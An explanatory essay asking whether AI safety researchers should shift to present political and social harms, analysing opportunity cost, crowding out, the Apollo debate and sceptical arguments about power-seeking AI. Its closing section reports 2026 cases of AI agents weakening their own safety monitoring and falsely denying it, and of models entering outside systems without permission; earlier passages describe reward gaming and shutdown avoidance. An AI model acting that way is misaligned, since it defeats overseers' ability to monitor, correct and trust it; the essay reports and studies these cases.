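# Should AI research give way to present political problems? The opportunity-cost argument against prioritising speculative risk

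## The proposal to turn from AI risk to present political problems

Critics of research on the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence, such as losing human control of future AI systems, often say that the researchers should apply their training to existing social and political problems instead. They argue that nobody has built the machines these researchers worry about, while poverty, racial discrimination and failing democratic institutions do damage every day. Some critics go further and say that AI research itself should stop until politics is in better order.

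Versions of this advice have appeared in scientific journals, newspapers and magazines since at least 2016. Many appeared again in the autumn of 2026, after employees of a leading AI company said publicly that the technology might kill everyone.

### The terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. *AI safety* is research on keeping advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, including systems that do not yet exist. A safety researcher might look for ways to tell whether a system is hiding its real goals from its testers. *AI ethics* is research on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI, mostly of systems already in use. An ethics researcher might ask why a bank's algorithm turns down applicants from one neighbourhood and not another. *Present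 harms* are harms that are already happening, whether caused by AI systems (bias, fraud, surveillance, job loss) or by other social and political failures.

That last definition is broad enough to cover two different proposals. The researcher's friend wants her to leave AI altogether. Most of the critics who have published the argument want a milder change, a shift of attention from future AI systems to present ones. A good argument for that shift doesn't by itself show that she should leave the field.

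Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that most of the labels for the two sides are misleading. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased police tool doesn't threaten the safety of the people it is used on. "Ethics" is a poor label for only one side, since concern for people in the distant future is also an ethical position. "Near term" is a poor description of discrimination that will continue for the foreseeable future. They also consider the picture of two hostile camps a stereotype, because the camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people who agree with parts of both.

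### Three claims

The friend's advice runs together three claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

The *crowding-out claim* is the causal claim that AI safety work takes effort from present problems. It is true of a researcher only if she would otherwise have worked on those problems. If she would instead have written trading software for a bank, her safety work takes nothing from the poor, however little it achieves. The same test applies to a foundation's grant, a minister's time or a newspaper's front page, and the answer may well differ in each case.

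The *better-use claim* is that the same effort would do more good on present problems. It compares what a year of a safety researcher's work does for safety with what it could do against poverty, regardless of what she would otherwise have done. The comparison therefore requires some view of how likely the catastrophe is and how far she can reduce the chance of it. Either this claim or the crowding-out claim could be true without the other. Even if safety work had crowded out nothing, she could still do more good by working on poverty. If safety research had instead drawn people away from poverty research, the better-use claim would still be false if they did more good in safety.

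The *pause claim* is that AI research should stop until societies have dealt with their political problems. It needs a premise that the other two claims do not supply, namely that stopping would help politics, or at least keep AI from making politics worse. Stopping the research would not by itself lead engineers to work on political problems such as electoral law.

"Pausing AI research" is also badly ambiguous, since it may mean pausing safety research or pausing development, the work that makes AI more capable. If safety researchers leave for politics while the companies carry on, more powerful systems will arrive and fewer people will understand how they fail. Halting development while safety research continues would give the safety researchers more time. The friend's career advice, if enough people took it, would amount to a pause in safety research. That works against the friend's wish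 that AI should wait for better politics, which is a wish to pause development.

### The dispute from 2016 to 2023

In October 2016 *Nature* published *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a comment by Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Ryan Calo, a legal scholar. They argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the systems that hospitals, courts and police forces already used, and that there was no agreed method for studying how those systems affected people over time.

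Crawford and Calo gave concrete evidence of harm. Journalists at ProPublica had found that the software many judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Police in Chicago used algorithmic "heat maps" to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting; a study found that the maps made certain people more likely to be targeted by police and did not reduce crime. A program for predicting complications of pneumonia advised doctors to send asthma patients home, although such patients are at high risk. It made this error because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care, so few of them appeared in its records as needing further care. Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and companies to put much more money into studying effects of this kind. They gave less evidence of the distraction itself.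 They observed that hypothetical scenarios had dominated public debate, but gave no figure for the researchers or money lost to them.

In an opinion piece for the *New York Times*, Crawford had already called worry about superintelligence (AI smarter than humans across a wide range of tasks) a distraction. Baum (2016) replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 6 October that nobody had to choose between present and future problems. He argued that engineers who want a military drone to spare civilians and engineers who want a future superintelligence not to attack people both need to stop a machine from doing unwanted damage as it pursues its goal. He also argued that governments with closer links to AI experts would make better policy on both. If that is right, the crowding-out claim is much weaker, because some work helps with both kinds of problem. Baum gave examples of such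 work but did not estimate how much of it there was.

The economist Daron Acemoglu sided with the critics in the *Washington Post* in 2021, writing that people should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted the line and objected that damage today is no evidence against damage tomorrow. Nobody thinks that because climate change feeds wildfires now, it cannot bring famine by 2100. This objection decisively answers anyone who thinks superintelligence is harmless *because* present AI is harmful. It does not answer the better-use claim, since a person can grant the future danger and still think the next hour of work should go to the present one.

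The same post raises a stronger objection, which is that Acemoglu put most weight on jobs, where the evidence was thin. A study that Acemoglu co-wrote found that workplaces exposed to AI cut back on other hiring, but it found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Acemoglu (2021), in *Harms of AI*, also conceded that there was "no conclusive evidence" that the wider set of costs was imminent or substantial. The paper argued for acting anyway because such costs might become hard or impossible to reverse, which is much the same reasoning used by people who worry about extinction.

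In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow and colleagues recount that other researchers, who were also trying to reduce AI's harm to society, attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative risks and disregarding the damage the industry was already causing. The best-known request to pause AI development therefore came from people worried about the future. The friend in the opening example, who wants both attention to present problems and a halt to AI, combines positions that were opposed in the public dispute of 2023.

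Two months later, a group of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) is still one of the more careful replies. It argues that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should be shutting down their data centres at once. Since they were not, they presumably thought that runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. In that case, the paper argues, the harms AI already does should come first, because people can reduce those now. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan also doubted that extinction from AI was as pressing as dangers outside the field, including the war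 in Ukraine and climate change.

This argument gives a reason for the better-use claim. Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme risks to stay in the conversation without dominating it. But their ranking depends heavily on timing, and it weakens the sooner the danger is expected.

### The revival in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported all three statements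 the next morning. These three did not think the danger was far off, whatever the signatories of 2023 had expected.

Within a week the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had joined calls for a slowdown, and critics had begun to answer, though they disagreed about whether the warnings were honest. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thought that question a waste of time and argued that, sincere or not, talk of extinction let executives avoid addressing known harms just as opposition to data centres was growing. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the extinction claims overblown. Gebru said that what was really happening was "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules on itself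 to its own advantage. In November, Duran (2026) opened a podcast interview with Gebru, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme.

The science writer Philip Ball thought the warnings were sincere. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he complained instead that journalists had not asked how Hubinger arrived at 10 per cent. He followed it in October with a longer essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, in which he blamed the public's readiness to believe such numbers on an industry that had set the terms of debate for years.

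Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, also found good reason to think that people at the companies meant what they said in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). But he argued that a decade of "doomer" talk had made the companies richer and more powerful because every alarm brought in more investors. This argument is quite different from the friend's advice. If Marcus is right, the warnings do harm by speeding AI up, and a safety researcher who works quietly and attracts no investors is hardly to blame.

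Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, gave the clearest statement of the crowding-out claim that autumn. In an interview with Mills (2026), published as *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he said that people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse, but that if the panic settled on extinction, nobody would be able to talk about anything else. Mollick was concerned with public attention, as Lennard and Ball chiefly were. Their concern does not settle what an individual researcher should do with her career, because even if news coverage of one risk displaces coverage of another, it does not follow that hiring a researcher to study one prevents a university from hiring someone to study the other.

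### How the list of present harms has changed

The phrase "present harms" has referred to different things over time. The title of Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) would have suited the *Nature* comment of ten years earlier, but the two pieces give different examples.

| Date | Source | Present or near-term harms named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Crawford and Calo | Bias in court risk scores, policing, advertising and lending |
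| October 2016 | Baum | Race and gender bias, violence by military robots, injuries from self-driving cars |
| 2021 | Acemoglu's article, in the summary by MIT News | Damage to the labour market, criminal justice and democratic debate |
| May 2023 | Lazar and colleagues | Inequality, loss of individual and collective freedom |
| September 2026 | Lennard | Data centres, AI in war |
| September 2026 | Ball | Fraud, child abuse imagery, breach of copyright, political deepfakes |
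| September 2026 | Jacobin | Unreliable AI in war and health care |
| November 2026 | Mollick, interviewed by Mills | Job loss, damage to schools |
| November 2026 | Gebru, interviewed by Duran | Environmental cost of data centres |

Algorithmic bias was the standard example in 2016. By 2026 the main examples were autonomous weapons and other military uses, job loss and data centres. Critics had already cited military robots in 2016 and jobs in 2021, so the change is one of emphasis, but it affects the argument. A court can correct or abandon a biased risk score while AI development carries on as before. Data centres strain their surroundings more as the industry grows, and job loss may well grow with the abilities of the models, so a pause in development would directly affect both. The harms cited in 2026 therefore give critics a reason to consider the pause claim, which the 2016 examples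 hardly did.

Job loss is also hard to classify as a present harm. Mollick described an effect on employment that is still largely to come, and wanted governments to prepare a response before it arrives. Safety researchers likewise expect a danger they cannot yet measure, and ask for the same kind of preparation.

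## What opportunity cost means, and how it differs from crowding out

Ryan Calo, who co-wrote the 2016 *Nature* comment, returned to the subject in the science magazine Undark in 2023. He granted that people could in theory attend to both the immediate and the long-term dangers of AI, but argued that in practice "money and attention are finite", so putting speculative risks above immediate harms had "significant opportunity costs".

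The economist David Henderson defines the opportunity cost of a resource as the value of its next-highest-valued alternative use. In his example, $12,000 is spent on a year at a state college, of which the student pays $4,000 in tuition and the government pays $8,000. A student who could have earned $20,000 in a job gives that up as well, which brings the true cost to $32,000. Room and board don't count, because the student would need food and housing anyway.

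The opportunity cost of a year of safety research is therefore the good the researcher could have done that year in the best other job open to her. If that job would have paid the same, her salary doesn't affect the comparison, just as room and board didn't.

Even economists get opportunity cost wrong. In *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, Ferraro and Taylor (2005) put a question from an introductory textbook to 199 economists and doctoral students at a conference. You have a free ticket to an Eric Clapton concert, which you cannot resell. Your next-best choice is to see Bob Dylan, who is playing the same night. A Dylan ticket costs $40, and you would pay up to $50 to see him. What is the opportunity cost of seeing Clapton? The answer is $10, because by missing Dylan you lose an evening worth $50 to you but keep $40. Only 21.6 per cent chose it, making it the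 least popular of the four options. Some of Ferraro and Taylor's colleagues defended $50 as the "gross" opportunity cost.

The difference between gross and net matters a good deal when the alternative is a new career. By staying in AI safety, the researcher gives up the good she would do elsewhere, minus whatever she would lose by switching, including any years of retraining.

*Crowding out* means that an increase in one thing causes a decrease in another. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reviews research on whether people give less to charity when the state spends more on welfare. Crowding out is "perfect" if each extra dollar from the government reduces private giving by a dollar, so the total stays the same. It can also be partial or absent, and public money sometimes attracts donations, perhaps because donors take a grant as a sign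 that a charity is good.

Laboratory experiments have found large crowding-out effects, but studies of actual giving mostly find small ones or none. One study followed 5,000 British charities that had applied for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005, and found that the grants did not displace the winners' other income. In the United States, state lottery revenue for education reduced private donations to education by 8 per cent. These results come from charities, not research fields, so they don't measure how much AI safety takes from other causes. But since donors' money is also finite, they do show that finite money doesn't by itself imply a one-for-one loss.

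### An example with a hundred researchers

Suppose that 100 people work in AI safety and that, if the field had never existed, 50 of them would be building more capable AI, 20 would be in finance, 25 would be in other sciences and 5 would be working on social problems. These numbers are invented. The table shows where the 100 work now, where they would have worked without the field, and where they would work if they all took the friend's advice.

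| | AI safety | More capable AI | Finance | Other science | Social problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the field | 0 | 50 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| After the friend's advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose 100 people work in AI safety, and five of them would otherwise have worked on social problems. AI safety has crowded out the work those five would have done on social problems. Its opportunity cost is much larger, because it covers what all 100 could have achieved in their best alternative work, including the 95 who would not have chosen social problems.

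Suppose that a year of work on social problems does 10 units of good and is the best alternative for each of the 100 people in the field. The crowding-out loss is 50 units a year, because the field drew only five people away from social problems. The opportunity cost counts all 100 people, so it is 1,000 units. If a year of safety research does 8 units of good, the field produces 800, and moving everyone to social problems would gain 200. The better-use claim is then true, even though most of the researchers would not otherwise have worked on social problems. If a year of safety research does 12 units, the claim is false, even for the five who would have.

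The example also shows that closing the field is different from redirecting its researchers. If funders stopped paying for safety research and everyone went where they would otherwise have gone, social problems would gain 5 researchers and AI development would gain 50. Closing the field would therefore help speed up AI development, even if a critic supported it in the hope of slowing AI down. To get all 100 onto social problems, somebody would have to persuade them to move and find them posts.

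A common reply to the critics is that attention is not a fixed resource. Baum made a version of this reply in 2016, when he remarked that nobody had to choose between present and future problems. It is a good answer to the crowding-out claim, because if alarm about AI brings in new money and people, other causes need not lose anything. But it does not answer the better-use claim. However many people join the effort, each can use a given hour only once, and it still makes sense to ask where that hour would do the most good.

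Calo's word "finite" doesn't distinguish opportunity cost from crowding out. An opportunity cost requires only that money and attention be finite. But Calo also wrote that putting a speculative risk of annihilation first "distracts from" the work of protecting people now. That would follow only if the total amount of money and attention were fixed, or grew too slowly to make up the loss.

### The premises of the redirection argument

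Put formally, the argument that safety researchers should turn to present problems runs roughly as follows.

1. Effort is limited.
2. Present problems are real and urgent.
3. The risk from advanced AI is speculative: its probability rests on argument and indirect evidence, because there is no record of past cases to count.
4. The effort that now goes into AI safety would do more good on present problems.
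5. Therefore that effort should move.

Few people dispute that present problems are real and urgent, though the evidence is thinner for some, such as the job losses Acemoglu describes, than for others. People do disagree about what it means for effort to be limited, including whether the supply of researchers, money and public attention is fixed and whether some projects serve both causes. They also disagree about how much evidence there now is for the danger called "speculative". In 2023, Calo saw no obvious path from the chatbots of the day to an AI that could form hostile intentions or escape every attempt to contain it.

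The argument depends mostly on the claim that the effort would do more good on present problems, and the three premises before it don't establish that. A speculative danger may still deserve more effort than a certain one if enough is at stake, so the comparison has to include both the probability and the size of the harm. An urgent problem also won't necessarily benefit from one more researcher. For example, electoral reform may be urgent but blocked because the governing party won't vote for it, however many people study it.

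Calo did offer a separate reason to expect little from work on extinction risk, predicting that it would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories. If the prediction were right, it would support the better-use claim however likely the catastrophe was. But Calo gave no evidence for it.

Even if the effort would do more good elsewhere, it does not follow directly that it should move. These particular researchers would have to do more good there, after allowing for what is lost when they change subject, and specialists may not be much use outside their specialty. The conclusion also assumes that people ought to work wherever they do the most good, a rule few of us apply to musicians.

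### Why safety researchers?

We don't apply the opportunity-cost argument to advertising executives, bond traders or most scientists, though an astronomer, for example, could also have spent her career working on poverty. It is fair to ask why critics apply it to AI safety researchers in particular.

However, Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, helps to identify a weakness in the question. A whataboutism is a reply that shifts attention from the case at hand to another case. In one of Bowell's examples, a father tells Billy to tidy his room, and Billy protests that his brother Bobby's room is just as bad. Bobby's mess doesn't excuse Billy, but if their father always picks on Billy, he may have to explain why. Similarly, the existence of astronomers doesn't refute the friend's advice, but it does mean the friend has to explain what is different about AI safety.

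The friend might say that many safety researchers chose their field to do good, so they are more likely to listen than a bond trader. That is a sensible reason to talk to them first, but it doesn't show that their work does less good than the trader's. Someone who wants more people working on social problems would gain most by recruiting those whose current work does the least good.

Another possible difference is that safety researchers and AI ethics researchers have similar skills and appeal to the same foundations, ministers and journalists. This is a better reason for singling out AI safety, but it supports the crowding-out claim, which needs evidence that when one side gains support, the other loses it.

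Or the friend may think that safety research is worthless, or that it does harm by making AI companies look more important than they are. Calo suspected that the industry's own warnings had a similar effect, and called doomsaying "great marketing". A researcher whose work does harm should stop even if she has nothing better to do. In that case her opportunity cost hardly matters, and the dispute is about what safety research achieves.

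### Dismissing a problem and ranking it

Defenders of AI safety sometimes accuse the critics of the *fallacy of relative privation*, which Bowell describes as rejecting an argument by appealing to a more serious problem. In Bowell's example, a radio listener heard that President Trump wanted to ban certain flavours of vape and texted in to ask, "What about guns?" If the listener meant that the government should leave vaping alone until it had dealt with guns, Bowell says, the argument may also rest on a false dilemma, since a government surely has the resources for both.

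Someone commits the fallacy by saying "Children are starving, so the danger from AI doesn't matter" or "AI might kill everyone, so a biased loan algorithm doesn't matter". In both cases the speaker dismisses one problem by pointing to another, without saying anything about the first.

Ranking the two is different. Someone who says that another year of work would do more against hunger than against AI risk can accept that both are serious. Even if the claim is false, it is relevant to how the researcher should spend the year, because it is about what the year would achieve. Bowell also gives an example of a comparison used well. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, when the disease had killed about 3,000 people, the journalist Owen Jones pointed out that air pollution killed seven million a year. He was asking governments to treat the climate crisis as urgently as the virus, not to do less about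 the virus.

A government can often follow advice like Jones's and do more about both problems, but the researcher cannot work full-time on both at once. "We can do both" is therefore a much better reply to criticism of a government than to advice about one person's career.

### Apollo and the poor

The dispute over the American space programme in 1969 and 1970 was very similar. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* recounts how the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led 25 poor families to the Kennedy Space Center the day before Apollo 11 launched. At the time, 31.1 per cent of African Americans lived in poverty, against 9.5 per cent of white Americans. Abernathy told Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, that the money would be better spent on feeding people. Paine replied that if leaving the rocket on the ground could solve those problems, "we would not push that button".

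Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun working in Zambia, put much the same objection to Ernst Stuhlinger, a senior NASA scientist. She asked how he could propose to spend billions of dollars on a voyage to Mars when children were starving. Stuhlinger (1970), in *Why Explore Space?*, gave two answers, one about crowding out and one about better use.

On crowding out, he argued that refusing NASA's budget would not send the money to hungry children, because Congress approved each agency's spending item by item. The money "would simply not be levied from the taxpayer", unless some other department had won approval for an increase. Space took about 1.6 per cent of a federal budget of some $200 billion, so a taxpayer with an income of $10,000 paid about $30 a year for it.

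This is a strong reply to the crowding-out claim, and Stuhlinger was careful to state the exception, but it does not answer the better-use claim. Congress could have cut the space budget and raised foreign aid in the same session, and Sister Mary Jucunda was asking whether that would have been better. Stuhlinger himself said he would gladly pay more tax to feed hungry children.

He also answered that space research would, in the long run, do more against hunger than many direct schemes. He said satellites could survey crops, soil and drought, and about a thousand inventions a year passed from the space programme into ordinary technology. He then told a "supposedly true" story about a German count who, some 400 years earlier, kept a man at his castle to grind lenses while plague was killing the townspeople. The townspeople were furious, but work of that kind produced the microscope, which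 did more for the sick than all the count's alms could have.

This answer rightly compares results, but the evidence for it is weak. Stuhlinger chose the example of the count's lens-grinder knowing how well microscopes had turned out, and the story leaves out everyone whose patron paid for years of work that came to nothing. Crop satellites also don't require a voyage to Mars. If the same engineers could have built the satellites directly, those satellites are part of the voyage's opportunity cost. Stuhlinger foresaw this objection and replied that people often make more progress on practical problems when they are pursuing a much harder goal. That may be true, but he did not compare the results of spending a dollar on space with those of spending it on farming research.

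Gil Scott-Heron's poem *Whitey on the Moon* (1970) is a taxpayer's version of the complaint. The speaker asks, "How come there ain't no money here?" A rat has bitten the speaker's sister and there is no money for the doctor. The landlord is raising the rent, already fifty dollars a week, and taxes take the whole pay cheque.

Stuhlinger's account of the budget makes this complaint stronger. If taxpayers would have kept the money that NASA spent, then the moon landing did take money from people like the speaker. It can't have been much, since by Stuhlinger's figures even someone on $10,000 a year paid less for space than a week of the speaker's rent. But the poem is also about who pays and who gets to go to the moon, and a calculation of opportunity cost that only adds up everyone's gains and losses leaves that out.

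Sylvia Drew Ivie, a civil rights lawyer who criticised the moon landing in 1969, told Smithsonian Magazine fifty years later that the country had had enough money to go to the moon and end poverty, but had lacked the desire to do both. Ivie and Stuhlinger therefore agreed that the space programme was not what kept people poor. For Ivie, this made the country's failure worse, because the landing had shown what it could do when it wanted to. A critic of AI research can similarly argue that a society able to find money and talent to study a remote danger has no excuse for neglecting hunger, without claiming that the research crowds out efforts to end it. This criticism is directed at the society and gives safety researchers no particular reason to resign.

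AI safety research differs from Apollo in an important way, because its defenders claim a direct benefit, which is that it may prevent a catastrophe. Stuhlinger had to defend the Mars voyage by its by-products, since the voyage itself would not feed anyone.

### How easily people forget the alternative

Some psychological evidence supports the critics, since people often overlook what else they could do with their money until someone reminds them. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked 150 students to imagine they could buy a DVD for $14.99. Seventy-five per cent said they would buy it when the other option read "Not buy", but 55 per cent did when it read "Keep the $14.99 for other purchases", even though the choice was the same.

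The same thing happened when people chose between two products. Among those willing to buy an iPod for either $399 or $299, the share who took the cheaper one rose from 37 to 73 per cent when the words "leaving you $100 in cash" appeared beside it. In a test with real money and mugs, the share who took the cheaper mug rose from 40 to 60 per cent, though with only 88 students that result was borderline.

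Later experiments have generally found smaller effects. In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) tested 957 people, drawn from the Swedish public and from international experts on setting priorities in health care. Participants acted as policy makers deciding whether to invest in a health programme. Reminding them that the money had other uses made them six to ten percentage points less likely to invest.

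Frederick and colleagues suspected that people neglect the opportunity cost of their time even more than that of their money. Safety researchers may well never have asked themselves what else they could do with their careers, and the same goes for tax lawyers and people who campaign against biased algorithms. The experiments show that a reminder changes what people choose, but they don't show that people choose better.

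The effect of a reminder also depends on which alternative it mentions. Frederick and colleagues found that telling people they would save $300 had much less effect when the suggested use was a weekend in Des Moines, Iowa. They also quote a 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower said that one heavy bomber cost as much as a modern brick school in more than 30 cities. Abernathy and Sister Mary Jucunda made a similar comparison between the space programme and helping hungry people, and the friend makes one for AI safety. Hardly anyone does this for advertising, which may be partly why advertisers so rarely hear the objection.

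A starving child is a powerful reminder that a researcher could be doing other work, but it can mislead her about her own opportunity cost, which depends on the jobs she could actually get and how good she would be at them. A specialist in testing language models might do a great deal for a famine relief agency, or she might spend two years learning what its staff already know.

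## What makes a risk speculative, and whether AI risk still is

The argument for moving safety researchers to present problems assumes that the risk from advanced AI is speculative. Strictly, this means only that there are no past cases to count. But critics also use the word to make other criticisms, and one may apply to a risk when the others don't.

### Four meanings of "speculative"

People who call a risk speculative may mean that it is improbable or far in the future. They may mean that there are no past cases, so nobody can calculate its frequency as an insurer does for house fires. Or they may mean that it depends on a long chain of assumptions, all of which must hold for disaster to follow.

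| Risk | Improbable | Distant in time | Without a record | Dependent on a long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of a very large asteroid | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Nuclear war | Disputed | No | Largely | No, though extinction from it is |
| Engineered pandemic | Disputed | Disputed | Largely | Partly |
| Loss of control over AI | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

A large asteroid impact is improbable but not speculative in the strict sense. The impact that killed off the dinosaurs happened about 66 million years ago, which suggests odds of very roughly one in a million per century. Geologists can check that figure against other craters, and predicting that such a collision would cause mass death takes little guesswork.

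A nuclear war could start at any time, but its probability is hard to estimate from past cases because the only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, happened when no other country had the bomb. Human extinction through nuclear war is more speculative, since soot would also have to ruin harvests around the world for years and every group of survivors would have to fail to feed itself. Natural pandemics have a long record, but nobody has confirmed a pandemic that began with an engineered pathogen. Somebody would have to make the pathogen and release it, and it would have to spread faster than doctors could respond.

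No AI system has ever taken control of a country, and the usual argument that one might take over the world has several steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, set out six: that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals; that they will have good reason to; that systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look worth using; that some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people; that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power; and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each step a rough probability and estimated the overall risk at about 5 per cent. He called this estimate highly unstable and later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

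A risk that depends on a long chain of steps isn't necessarily improbable. If each of six steps has a 60 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the combined probability is just under 5 per cent, but at 90 per cent each it is 53 per cent. So a sceptic has to show which steps are weak.

### The sceptics' case

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will all seek it. He separates three claims within it: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument that AI will cause this catastrophe needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of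 his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Defenders of the argument reply that training often gives AI systems the wrong goals, and Thorstad accepts this. One system, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. But these were simple systems making small mistakes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a far worse mistake, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours to speed up its drug trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he considered far from the best, the model refused and gave sound moral reasons.

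He also discusses a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose a program can either enter one of two rooms, each with several states it can move between, or be off, which is a single state it can never leave. Across all the ways of assigning rewards to these states, the highest reward is usually in one of the rooms, because they contain more states. A program that maximises its reward will therefore avoid being off under most assignments.

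Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is a long way from overthrowing humanity, a step that Turner and colleagues only conjecture. Their reasoning also implies an implausibly easy fix. If designers replaced the off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the program couldn't return, most programs should choose to count sheep for ever. If a clever program would instead treat counting sheep much like being off, then the number of states isn't a good guide to its behaviour. Counting options doesn't predict human behaviour either, because people don't acquire their values by random shuffling. Thorstad is unlikely to harm an old lady crossing the street, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

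This exposes a serious gap in the argument for catastrophe, and Thorstad claims little more than that. He concludes that such doubts may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. The doubts don't show that the probability of catastrophe is near zero, since a conclusion can be true even when the leading arguments for it fail. The evidence from GPT-4o is also thin, because a model that rejects a monstrous plan described to it may still do harm hours into a task, when a harmful action is one of many possible shortcuts.

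Other routes to catastrophe don't require an AI that seeks power. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, partly by making dangerous technologies easier to create. Nielsen therefore thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the whole risk because rogue AI seems implausible. Computer scientist David Duvenaud told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' instructions. Thorstad's objections don't rule out either route, though each depends on its own assumptions.

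In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues looked at the physical obstacles to AI wiping out humanity. They wrote that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat, and that none of these applied to AI. AI systems depend on people for electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive. Killing them would make sense only once mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without human workers. Robotics was advancing much more slowly than software, and each step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. An AI might manipulate people into building what it needed, but Richards and colleagues thought the best defence was to tackle present-day scams and misinformation.

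As of December 2026, nobody has built that economy, so the physical obstacles remain a good reason to doubt that AI could soon do without people. They are a weaker reason to doubt that people could permanently lose control, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. AI could have control while still depending on people, as rulers have often depended on the people they oppressed. The checkpoints are also useful only if people recognise them in time and are willing to stop.

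The critics of autumn 2026 paid less attention to such obstacles. Ball wrote that the real counter-argument was about framing, not probabilities. He objected to the assumption that the people making a technology must know best where it will lead. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied "Wow". Ball is right that neither man was reporting a measurement, and skill at building AI systems is not a record of successful forecasts about them. But this leaves the probability unknown and doesn't show that it is low. Marcus did reject the prediction, in the title of his article, but his complaint that alarm attracts investors is about the prediction's effects, and a true prediction could have the same effects.

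### The evidence from 2026

AI companies now report real misconduct by their own systems. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Four days later the company described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

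Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four times that Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during security tests from the same outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An earlier, much smaller search had missed one of the four.

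There is now a record of highly capable systems going beyond what their makers allowed, which hardly existed in 2023. This record partly answers Thorstad's point that the examples of wrong goals came from very simple programs, but it does not show any system trying to disempower humanity. In Anthropic's tests, the models had been given reason to think that nothing real was at stake, and an agent that weakens monitoring to finish a job may have no goal beyond finishing it. We also can't estimate the probability of extinction from these cases, because nobody knows how often small failures of AI systems would grow into large ones. Aviation engineers learn a lot from near misses, but they also have crashes to compare them with.

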